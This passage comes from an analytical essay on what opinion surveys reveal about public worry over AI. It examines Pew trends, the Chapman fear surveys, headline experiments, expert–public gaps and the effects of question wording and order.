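The researchers' risk ratings varied more from one statement to another, with a standard deviation of about 31 points compared with 19 for the public. Brauner and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more nuanced views. Some of the researchers' variation is noise, because only about 25 of them rated each statement, compared with about 230 members of the public. But removing the noise lowers their figure only to about 29, so they seem to distinguish more sharply between statements. The statement being rated accounts for roughly 11% of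 the variance in individual risk ratings among the public and 21% among the researchers. Most of the rest comes from differences between people and from random error.

The public's ratings also reflect an overall feeling about AI more than the researchers' ratings do. Members of the public who rated AI as riskier also tended to rate it as less useful, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the researchers. A habit of choosing high numbers can't explain this, because it would raise ratings of both risk and usefulness. The affect heuristic, in which people judge risks and benefits by how they feel about something overall, is a better explanation.

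### Distinct beliefs that may be wrong

Some ratings of AI threats are hard to take at face value. Brauner and colleagues asked respondents to assume that each development had come true, then rate how good or bad it would be. On average, the public rated AI destroying humanity at −43.4 and AI leading to personal loneliness at −43.5. Hardly anyone can really believe that the two would be equally bad. Some respondents were probably rating how seriously they took the idea, and others may have been joking or clicking through. The researchers surveyed separated the two more, at −81 and −48. Ratings of extreme and unfamiliar outcomes evidently need more caution than ratings of job losses or fraud.

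People's ratings of risk were also only weakly related to how likely they thought each outcome was. Across the 71 statements, average likelihood and average risk correlated at 0.15 among the public and 0.04 among the researchers.

Where the public and the researchers disagreed about likelihood, at least one group must be badly calibrated, and it isn't always the public. The public thought it more likely than the researchers did that AI would independently write scientific articles within ten years, and the researchers now look too cautious on that question. The public also thought it fairly likely that people would lose control of AI (18). The researchers did not (−24), but they build AI for a living, which may make them slow to believe this could happen.

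Bias is a clearer case where the public may be mistaken. It came tenth of 16 in Clearer Thinking's survey and ranked below security and job losses worldwide. The German public gave AI that favors certain groups a likelihood of 13, while the researchers, who work with these systems, gave it 67, higher than almost any other item they considered harmful. People may be less worried about bias because they don't expect much of it, and that belief is about one AI threat in particular.

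## Whether worry follows events, information and knowledge

Some beliefs behind people's ratings of AI threats may be wrong, but people could correct them as they learned more. If worry about AI came mainly from temperament, it would change slowly and respond little to news or knowledge. Polls have now run long enough to show how quickly Americans' worry about AI changes, and researchers have tested the effect of headlines and compared the public with experts.

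### Fourteen points in under eight months

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% to 52%, but not steadily. The last column of the table comes from *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), which tracked how many people had heard or read a lot about AI from 2022 to 2025.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Heard or read a lot about AI |
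|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 26% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 33% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | |

Almost all of the rise in worry came between December 2022 and August 2023. In 2021, Pew Research Center's question introduced AI as computer programs "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do". Pew then changed the question, but it used the same wording in 2022 and 2023. It also began interviewing some people by phone after June 2024, too late to affect the jump.

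A whole country's temperament doesn't change this fast. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about two weeks before the December survey. Few people had used it by then, but over the next few months millions tried it and the press covered AI constantly. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These things happened at about the same time, so the poll can't show whether people were responding to the technology or to what they read about it.

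The figure then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years, which is harder to explain. AI systems became far more capable over that period, so worry should have kept rising if it followed their abilities closely. The figure may have held steady partly because Pew asks people to weigh their concern against their excitement, so somebody whose hopes and fears both grew would give the same answer every year.

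Answers to a more specific question did change. The share of people who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, while the share who expected little difference fell from 14% to 10%. A darker general mood should also have raised concern about AI in daily life, but that rose by only one point.

### How much more anxious Americans would have to be

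Rising anxiety could in principle have produced Pew's figures. If people's underlying worry about AI follows a bell curve, and everyone above a fixed point on it says they are more concerned than excited, that point was 0.33 standard deviations above the average when 37% of people were above it, and at the average when 50% were, in 2025. Average worry would therefore have risen by 0.33 standard deviations by 2025, and by 0.38 by 2026, when the share reached 52%.

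A correlation of 0.2 between anxiety and AI worry means that someone who is one standard deviation more anxious than average is, on average, 0.2 standard deviations more worried about AI. To raise AI worry by 0.33, average anxiety would have to rise by

0.33 / 0.2 = 1.7 standard deviations

The average American in 2025 would then be more anxious than about 95% of Americans were in 2021. Even the highest correlation in the studies of anxiety and AI, 0.34 from Germany, would require average anxiety to rise by one standard deviation.

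General anxiety does not seem to have risen enough to explain the jump in Pew's figure. In the US National Health Interview Survey, the share of adults with at least mild symptoms of anxiety rose from 15.6% in 2019 to 18.2% in 2022, or about 0.1 standard deviations. By the same arithmetic, that would add less than one point to Pew's figure. A rise of 1.7 standard deviations would have given about three-quarters of American adults symptoms of anxiety, and a rise of one standard deviation about half. The 2022 survey came before Pew's jump, but doctors would almost certainly have noticed an increase that large in 2023.

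The calculation assumes that the correlation between anxiety and worry about AI across people also holds over time, and that anxiety causes the worry. If some of the correlation arises because AI makes people anxious, anxiety would have to rise even more.

General risk sensitivity is a more plausible explanation for Pew's jump than anxiety, because it predicts ratings of individual hazards much better. In Finland and Fresno, people's ratings of other hazards explained 36% to 48% of the variance in their rating of each hazard, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. At that strength, a rise of about half a standard deviation in general sensitivity would be enough to produce the jump. But it would also have made people more afraid of other things, and a fear held by half the public would have spread to about 63%.

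### Other fears over the same years

Chapman University has asked Americans about dozens of fears almost every year for more than a decade, and reports how many people are "afraid" or "very afraid" of each. Corrupt government officials have come first every time. According to Chapman University (2024), 79.6% of people feared them in 2020–21 and 65.2% in 2024, which was more than five points higher than in 2023. This fear therefore fell by about 19 points between 2020–21 and 2023, roughly the period when concern about AI rose by 14. A single fear is weak evidence, particularly one that probably depends on who is in government, but a fall is the opposite of what we would expect from a general rise in fear.

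People sometimes become more afraid of many things at once. In 2015, corrupt officials were the only item that more than half of Americans feared, but by 2018 more than half feared each of the top ten. "Americans are more afraid of everything," said Ed Day, a sociologist on the project. A pollster who had asked about AI in both years might well have reported growing worry about AI when people had simply become more fearful in general.

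The two most recent surveys show opposite trends. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) gives figures in both years for 62 fears, of which 41 rose and 21 fell. The median change was a rise of 1.3 points. Fear of "technology that I don't understand" rose from 22.2% to 25.9%. Fear of AI replacing people in the workforce rose from 46.8%, the figure in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024), to 49.2%. Chance could produce changes of about this size, since Chapman surveyed only 1,015 adults in 2025, according to Popular Science's *What Americans fear most in 2025* (2025).

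Some of the larger changes look like artefacts. Fear of being unable to pay off college debt almost doubled in a year, from 22.2% to 43.1%, probably mainly because the group answering the question changed.

The researchers added new questions on AI for 2026, and two of the answers entered the top ten. The 2026 figures below come from Ayhan (2026), *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, a Turkish translation of a news report on the survey.

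| Top ten fears of 2026 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% | 61.1% |
| US involvement in another world war | 55.3% | 58.0% |
| AI harming the political process | not asked | 51.9% |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 58.9% | 51.8% |
| A loved one dying | 55.3% | 50.6% |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| AI hurting the economy | not asked | 49.7% |
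| Government tracking of personal data | 52.7% | 48.9% |
| Biological warfare | 52.3% | 48.2% |
| Terrorist attack | 49.9% | 47.3% |

The headline of Tangermann's *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer* (2026) is based on a difference of 0.1 percentage points, 51.9% for AI and 51.8% for a loved one getting cancer. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, one of the Chapman sociologists, warned that the top ten fears give an incomplete picture, because many fears were lower than the year before.

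AI's arrival in the list is not evidence of a rise either, because these two questions were new and seven of the eight other fears had fallen. In 2025, 49.2% feared AI replacing workers, which would have been enough for eighth place in 2026. That fear missed the top ten in 2026, although Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) puts it in the top 25. Fewer than 47.3%, the tenth-place figure, must therefore have reported it, so the one AI fear that Chapman has followed seems to have fallen slightly, along with most of the others.

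The two series therefore support different conclusions for different years. The 2023 jump appears to have been specific to AI, though only one other fear was available for comparison. But over the past two years, fear of AI taking jobs has risen and fallen roughly as other fears have, which is what a general tendency to give fearful answers would produce. Some of the remaining changes in fears seem to follow events. Christopher Bader, who leads the survey, thinks the recent conflict with Iran increased Americans' fear of a world war.

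### More news without more worry

If hearing about AI makes people worry, concern should rise with awareness, but Pew's figures only partly fit this. From 2022 to 2023, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose seven points and the share who were mostly concerned rose 14. Over the next two years, awareness rose another 14 points while concern fell two. Early coverage may have already worried everyone it could, or the content of the coverage may have mattered more than the amount.

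Awareness of AI has risen most among young adults. The share of under-30s who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2022 to 62% in 2025, while among people aged 65 and over it rose by 13 points to 32%. Young adults are also more pessimistic on several questions. Among under-30s, 61% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with about four in ten people aged 65 and over. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that in 2026 under-30s were the age group most likely to think AI would be bad for society and for them personally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that their concern was still rising. These figures fit poorly with the idea that people fear AI because it is unfamiliar.

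Individuals who use AI a lot do worry about it less, though, according to Chapman's 2026 survey. David Brancaccio of Marketplace said he couldn't tell from the data whether using AI builds trust or enthusiasts simply use it more. Pew's trend supports the second explanation. About half of US adults were using chatbots by early 2026, up substantially from the summer of 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026). If using chatbots made people much calmer, overall concern should have fallen, unless something else was increasing it by the same amount.

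In 2025, Pew also asked the 57% of respondents who rated the risks of AI as high to explain why. They most often mentioned AI weakening human skills and relationships. This reason is about AI, but it is also a prediction that very few of them could have checked.

### Five headlines

Experiments can separate the effect of news from everything else that happened in 2023. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harm AI already does, as some critics of that talk argue. Across three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, or to read nothing.

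Hoes and Gilardi had one group read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, one about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. They took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in style. They recruited all participants online. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

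Participants then rated three things. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be able to cause, a given problem. "Likelihood" was the chance of the problem happening within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it did. Hoes and Gilardi had separated likelihood from impact after the first experiment because they realized answers to the capability question might mix the two.

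The table shows how much higher or lower the people who read about catastrophe rated each item than the people who read nothing.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
| Capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
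| Capability to cause present harms (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the bold figures were still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 preregistered predictions. Without the correction, about three of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

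The headlines reliably made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms was a drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of those harms, which narrowly missed significance. The drop appeared in the second experiment, in which each person rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind. It disappeared in the larger third experiment, in which each person rated all of the statements. Whatever people read, they thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

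Participants' ratings of catastrophic and present risks also fell into two factors, which is further evidence that people tell AI threats apart. But they rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, even though they were asked to suppose it had happened. This is hard to believe, as is the German public's rating of the destruction of humanity as no worse than loneliness.

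The effect was also partly specific to the subject of the headlines. In Johnson and Tversky's experiment, a sad story raised estimates of unrelated dangers as much as related ones. Here, headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of present harms by about half to two-thirds as much as they raised ratings of catastrophe. So some general gloom about AI may have spread to the ratings of present harms, but people were also responding to what the headlines said. Part of that spread may be reasonable, since a technology powerful enough to threaten humanity could presumably do lesser damage too.

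Press coverage is a plausible cause of the 2023 jump in concern about AI. Reading five headlines shifted one belief about AI by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Answers on such scales often have a standard deviation of about 1.2, which would make the effect about a fifth of a standard deviation. Pew's measure of general concern moved by 0.36 standard deviations between December 2022 and August 2023, so the shift after five headlines would be more than half as large, though in a single belief. However, participants gave their ratings straight after reading, and readers may forget five headlines within days.

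Longer descriptions of the threats made no clear difference to Clearer Thinking's participants, and neither did the expert report that Frey mailed to Swiss households. One difference in design is that Hoes and Gilardi compared their readers with people who had read nothing.

The experiment shows that many people revise their beliefs about AI in response to new information, which is necessary for those beliefs to be informed. It doesn't show that the beliefs are informed, because a headline mostly reports that somebody has made an alarming claim. Raising one's estimate of the risk after reading it is sensible only if newspapers tend to report such claims when they are well founded.

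### The finite pool of worry

Hoes and Gilardi tested a special case of an older hypothesis, the "finite pool of worry": people have only so much capacity for concern, so a new worry crowds out an old one. If it is right, growing concern about AI should make people less concerned about something else, such as climate change.

This seems to conflict with the finding that people who worry about one hazard tend to worry about others. If everyone had the same total amount of worry, people who worried more about one hazard would worry less about the rest, and the correlations between worries would be negative on average, but surveys repeatedly find that they are positive.

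The two ideas are compatible if people's pools differ in size. In the first section's example, Carla gave cycling, pesticides and AI ratings of 4, 6 and 8, a total of 18, while Ana gave 1, 3 and 5, a total of 9. Suppose both read something alarming about AI, raise their AI rating by two points and lower the other two ratings by one point each. Carla now gives 3, 5 and 10, and Ana gives 0, 2 and 7. AI has displaced other worries for both, yet Carla still worries more than Ana about all three topics. A survey that compares people at one moment would find only the positive correlation.

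Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020), in *Credible Threat*, looked for both effects in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They surveyed 3,203 American internet users, who answered up to ten questions to get past a website's paywall. Half of the randomly assigned questionnaires were about the coronavirus and half about climate change. A quarter of the participants then ticked which of six policies they supported, three addressing each threat.

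People were more likely to support policies against the threat they had answered questions about, whether the coronavirus or climate change. Bostrom and colleagues take this as evidence for a limited pool. But people who supported policies against one threat were also disproportionately likely to support policies against the other, which the researchers call "crowding in". They suggest that someone who thinks one global threat needs a strong government response will tend to think the same of another.

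The evidence that people have a limited pool of worry is weaker than it first appears. Answering nine questions about the coronavirus brings it to mind, and a person who then ticks the vaccine box has not necessarily stopped worrying about the climate. Attention is certainly limited, but the experiment can't show that worry is. The evidence for crowding in, where one worry increases others, also has a weakness, because some people tick more boxes than others whatever the list contains.

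For AI, the direct evidence is mostly against displacement. Reading about extinction did not reliably reduce concern about bias or job losses, and fear of AI taking jobs rose in 2025 along with most other fears. In 2026, Chapman's respondents had two prominent new AI fears, and seven of the eight other top fears fell. Displacement is a doubtful explanation, because fear of AI taking jobs seems to have fallen too, and fear of a world war rose. Settling the matter would require questioning the same people repeatedly to see whether those who become more worried about AI become less worried about anything else.

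### People who know more

A worry that depends on ignorance should be weaker among people who know the subject. In 2024, Pew put the same questions to more than 5,000 members of the public and more than 1,000 American experts who had written about AI. According to The Next Web (2026), 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. About half of the public (51%) were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts.

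The gap between AI experts and the public in Pew's comparison is one of the largest between any two groups in the research on AI worry, but knowledge is only one possible cause. People who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to go into the field, and they then earn their living from it. Sjöberg's Swedish experts differed from the public on nuclear waste but agreed with it on unrelated hazards, which ruled out a generally calm temperament as the explanation. Pew's comparison covered only AI, so it can't rule that out.

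In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) found similar gaps in a smaller, mostly European survey of 76 people who research or build AI and 212 who don't. Among the practitioners, 31% thought companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners stand to gain from easier access to data, while many other people see AI as a threat to their jobs. Explaining to the public how AI works would not close a gap like this.

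Experts worry less than the public about some AI risks, but not all. The German researchers in Brauner's study saw more risk in biased AI than the public did. If the public knew what researchers know, it would probably worry less about some threats and more about bias.

Evidence from the public avoids some of these problems, because most people don't make a living from AI. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were no less worried than the rest. But self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge. Loakman and Lin cite a 2020 study of the Australian public in which most people had an adequate working understanding of AI, including people who thought they didn't.

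Tests with right and wrong answers measure knowledge better. In 2025, the marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported several studies in which people who scored lower on a test of AI literacy were keener to use AI, seemingly because they found it more magical. Yet the same people tended to think AI less ethical and to be more afraid of its effect on humanity. People who knew more were both less fearful and less impressed, so you can't tell how well someone understands AI from whether they are for or against it.

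### After several days of evidence

Experts have interests, and a knowledge test only ranks people by what they already know. A citizens' jury is another way to find out what members of the public would think if they were informed. Organizers recruit a small group chosen to resemble the population, have them question specialists who disagree, and let them discuss the evidence together before they vote.

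Over five days in 2019, two British juries of 18 people each chose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the jurors preferred accuracy. For hiring and dealing with offenders, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. They argued that a rejected job applicant could learn from an explanation, and that explanations help people find bias. General unease about AI would not explain why their preferences differed between medicine and hiring.

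A larger exercise tested whether deliberation changes people's overall opinion. In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta had about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing materials and then discuss AI chatbots online. On average, participants became more positive about AI's effects, which suggests that some worry in ordinary polls comes from not having thought much about the subject. But Meta makes chatbots and chose the topic, and a discussion of autonomous weapons might have made people more negative.

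Neither exercise found that people stopped worrying once they understood AI. After five days, the British jurors still wanted safeguards, and they could now say where they were needed and why.

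## What a survey of AI worry can be taken to show

Unlike the British jurors, people answering an AI poll have a few seconds and a handful of options. Journalists, campaigners and politicians still conclude from the answers, for example, that half the country is worried or that the public wants regulation. If the answers reflect a general tendency to worry, that weakens some of these conclusions much more than others.

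### How many people are worried

Pew's 52% shows that about half of Americans choose the worried answer when Pew asks them about AI. It does not show that half of Americans have thought about AI and concluded that it is dangerous, because the 52% includes people who would give a worried answer about almost anything. A larger sample would not remove them, and Pew's margin of error covers only random variation in who was sampled.

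A pollster could estimate how much of the worry is specific to AI by asking the same people the same question about something else, such as the increased use of self-checkout machines. If 50% were more concerned than excited about those, the 52% for AI would be very weak evidence of a distinct worry. If only 15% were, most of the worry would be a response to AI, or at least to what people have heard about it.

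### Who worries more

Differences between groups are weaker evidence of a distinct judgment about AI, because some groups rate hazards of every kind higher than others do. Women were more likely than men to worry about living near busy roads and Schiphol airport's flight paths, and Clearer Thinking found that women were also more concerned about AI. The gender gap in worry about AI may therefore reflect a known difference in how women and men view risk in general.

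Differences between parties can mislead in the same way. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats think the risks of AI are very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that in a Gallup survey the following month, Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues. Democrats have reasons to take a dark view of the country's problems generally while a Republican is in the White House, so some of the 24-point gap between the parties probably doesn't reflect disagreement about AI specifically.

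The useful figure is the gap between two groups' worry about AI minus the usual gap between them on other subjects, so the survey has to cover both. Sometimes this comparison strengthens the conclusion that one group is especially worried about AI. In the 2015 Chapman survey, older Americans were more afraid than younger ones of robots and AI but less afraid of unemployment, which a generally fearful temperament can't explain.

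### Which threats worry people most

A general tendency to worry distorts rankings least, because someone who adds three points to every rating leaves the order of the ratings unchanged.

Asking people to choose between threats removes the problem, because a person who worries about everything still has to pick one. In its September poll, Quinnipiac University asked which concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

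Researchers can extend this to long lists with maximum difference scaling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. Because everyone made the same number of choices, lenient and harsh raters counted equally. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst.

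The researchers come from advocacy groups and wanted to know which messages would move people to act, so their results don't show what people fear most. The method would work just as well for ranking fears, but it can't measure how worried people are. Someone terrified of all 18 threats and someone barely troubled by any of them could make identical choices.

The order of the worries may also reflect people's views of fraud, war and unemployment more than their views of AI, as conservatives' answers about AI and inequality suggested.

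### What has changed

A rise in worry is easier to attribute to AI when a poll also tracks other subjects, as Chapman's survey of fears does. Gizmodo describes another such poll, in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters but had risen more over the past year than any other. A darker national mood can't move one issue up the list. AI had more room to rise than an issue already near the top, so the direction of the change is better evidence than its size.

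### Whether worried people want regulation

Support for regulating AI is so high that differences in worry can explain very little of the variation in it. Labow reports that eight in ten adults think the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to set guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slow development.

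A lot of the support for safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll came from people who didn't report concern about human survival, though people often treat such support as a consequence of worry. Of the adults polled, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 27% weren't concerned or had no opinion. Even if every concerned person supported the standards, the remaining 13 points of support must have come from that 27%, so at least about half of that group wanted the standards anyway. They may worry about other harms from AI, or they may simply think that companies should meet safety standards, as they would for lifts and aircraft.

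Some of the support may also come from people who agree with whatever they read. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It also asked whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, with 7 as the most worried answer. A respondent who tends to choose answers on the right-hand side of a scale would seem both worried and keen on regulation. The questionnaire includes a partial check, because on a question about how predictable AI's consequences are, 7 is the reassuring answer.

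The usual way to find out whether general worry produces the link between AI worry and support for regulation is to compare people who have the same level of general worry. A partial correlation estimates what the link would be among such people. Take an invented example in which AI worry correlates at 0.40 with support for regulation, and general worry correlates at 0.40 with AI worry and 0.30 with support. Multiplying the last two figures gives 0.12, which is the correlation that general worry would create between the other two if nothing else connected them. Subtracting it from 0.40 leaves 0.28. Because general worry also accounts for some of the variation in each answer, the result has to be rescaled to the variation that remains:

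(0.40 − 0.40 × 0.30) / √((1 − 0.40²) × (1 − 0.30²)) = 0.28 / 0.874 = 0.32

The shared variance falls from 16% to 10%, so most of the link between AI worry and support remains. To remove it completely, general worry would have to correlate at about 0.63 with both.

However, the 0.32 could be too high, because controlling for a badly measured trait removes only part of its influence. Suppose the researcher measured general worry with a couple of hasty questions, and half the variance in the score is noise. General worry's real correlations with the other two would then be about 0.57 and 0.42, and the partial correlation would be 0.21.

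It could also be too low, because controlling for general worry can remove real judgment. A woman might conclude from years of news that regulators give in to large companies, and so worry about pesticides, food additives and AI and want stricter rules for all of them. Her worry about pesticides goes into her general worry score, so the calculation counts her view of regulators as a nervous disposition. The same applies to the warehouse worker with no savings.

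Trippenbach and colleagues think that many people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less secure. They infer this partly from better-off people being more optimistic about AI and trusting institutions more. That pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't show what any individual has in mind. If they are right, a researcher who controls for general worry will exclude much of what people think is wrong with AI.

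Worry about AI can also increase general worry. Someone who reads about voice cloning may start to worry more about burglars, banks and strangers on the phone. Controlling for general worry would then hide some of AI's effect.

The raw correlation includes everything AI worry shares with general worry, while the partial correlation removes all of it. If the measure of general worry is good, the right value is probably between 0.32 and 0.40, and the calculation can't narrow it further.

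### Whether people have understood a danger

If worry about AI comes partly from a general tendency to worry, that most weakens the claim that the public has understood a particular threat. Quinnipiac's 73%, for example, does not show that Americans accept the argument that advanced AI could escape human control. More of the same respondents were concerned about humans misusing AI than about AI acting by itself, so many of the 73% may have been thinking of terrorists or governments. Others may have had no particular threat in mind because they worry about most things.

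A survey gives better evidence of understanding if respondents who hold a relevant belief are more worried than those who don't. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025), for example, asked Indonesian respondents whether they thought current AI had privacy problems and whether they were concerned about AI.

| Belief about privacy | People | Concerned about AI |
|---|---|---|
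| AI has privacy problems | 363 | 44.9% |
| Unaware of the issue | 251 | 31.4% |
| AI has no privacy problems | 197 | 26.9% |

The 18-point difference between the top and bottom rows is in the direction one would expect if people worry for a reason, but it is modest. Across those two groups, belief and concern correlate at about 0.18, so belief explains about 3% of the variance in concern. Of the people who were concerned, 45% either saw no privacy problems or hadn't heard of any, so something else must have worried them. The worry may also have caused the belief, because a person who already dislikes AI will readily agree that it has privacy problems.

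Dreksler and colleagues found that understanding AI can make people more optimistic about it overall but more concerned about certain risks. A single question about AI in general mixes these two effects.

### Naming a danger and ticking it

Even where disposition isn't a problem, the form of the question can greatly change the answer. Fox News warns under the results of an AI poll that question wording and order can influence results.

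People cite AI as a likely cause of human extinction much less often when they write their own answers than when they choose from a list. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises funders, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% of adults would name AI. The polling company YouGov asked Britons a similar question in 2023 but let them tick up to three items from a list.

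| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Ticked on YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

YouGov's respondents mostly ticked two items, while Rethink Priorities' mostly wrote three, so one would expect every figure in the right-hand column to be lower, but AI's is nearly twice as high. Nuclear war's is higher too, but many people in the open survey just wrote "war", which went into a separate category. AI accounts for about 3% of all answers without a list and about 8% with one.

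Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. People may not think of AI until they see it listed, and then find it plausible, or they may think of it but feel silly writing it down. The year between the surveys may also matter, since AI got heavy news coverage in 2023. Both surveys are now old, and I expect more people would name AI today.

An earlier Rethink Priorities survey instead asked Americans to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, but the most common was around 1%. So a campaigner or a sceptic could make the same fear look widespread or fringe without misquoting the data.

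An open question reduces one problem, because a person who worries about everything can list only three worries. But that limit makes it useless for finding out whether worries go together. Anyone who writes "climate change" has one less space for AI, so the format itself makes the answers correlate negatively. Rethink Priorities tried two statistical corrections and found no connection strong enough to emphasize. It recommends asking people to rate every risk instead.

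The limit also distorts comparisons between groups. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI, although AI wasn't in the party's manifesto. They were also much less likely to name climate change, which may simply have left them room to name AI.

### Worry and priority

AI ranks even lower when people have to weigh it against other problems. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an October AP-NORC poll that let people choose several issues. In that poll, 35% of adults called AI one of the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the war in Iran. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) describes an election-day survey in which voters could choose only one issue. About four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the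 state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, and 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

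The widest gap between worry and priority comes from a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and also made AI a priority. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else who made AI a priority. Both figures are rough because of rounding, but thinking extinction likely seems to have had almost no effect on how people ranked AI.

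The low ranking of AI among voters' concerns fits the dispositional reading rather well. A person who worries about everything can rate AI as very dangerous but has no reason to rank it first. The ranking also fits other explanations. Voters may think that politicians can't do anything about AI, or that the danger is decades away and expenses like rent are more urgent. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. The low ranking is good evidence that AI won't decide many votes, but it does little to show that people don't mean what they say about the risk.

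### The order of the questions

Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, tested how much question order matters. They asked each of 1,352 Americans about one of four hazards: tornadoes, lead contamination, heatwaves or poor air quality. Everyone answered a general question, "How risky is [hazard]?", and 13 specific ones about how likely the hazard was, how severe it would be and how they felt about it. A randomly chosen half answered the general question first.

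People who answered the general question first rated the risk at 4.08 out of 5 on average, and people who answered it last rated it at 3.74. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, nearly as large as the rise in Pew's measure of AI concern between 2022 and 2023. Pollsters who want to track worry therefore need to keep a question's position and wording the same every year, because moving the question could create a false trend.

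Answers to the questions about severity and feelings, including "how concerned are you", also fell from 3.29 to 2.98 when the likelihood questions came first. The likelihood answers didn't change with the order. Meier and Song suggest that thinking first about how often tornadoes strike one's town makes the subject less frightening. An AI poll that opened with a list of alarming threats might well have the opposite effect, though nobody in this experiment rated AI.

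The order of the questions also affected how closely the answers matched. A one-point difference in people's specific ratings went with a 0.61-point difference in their general rating when the general question came first, and a 0.72-point difference when it came last. A researcher could therefore make AI worries look more unified just by asking the general question last.

Meier and Song advise asking the general question first, because answers there depend less on the rest of the questionnaire. That is sensible for comparing surveys, but the first answer isn't obviously better. Putting the general question last changed the ratings of people who enjoyed analytical thinking more than those of others, so the lower figure it produced may be what people think once they have considered the details.

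### A survey that could separate the readings

A better survey would start with one general question about AI, so that earlier questions couldn't influence the answer. It would then mix AI threats at random with at least as many other hazards, including new technologies, such as gene-edited crops, and hazards unrelated to technology, such as house fires and burglary. If most of the list were about AI, the "general" factor would measure attitudes to AI.

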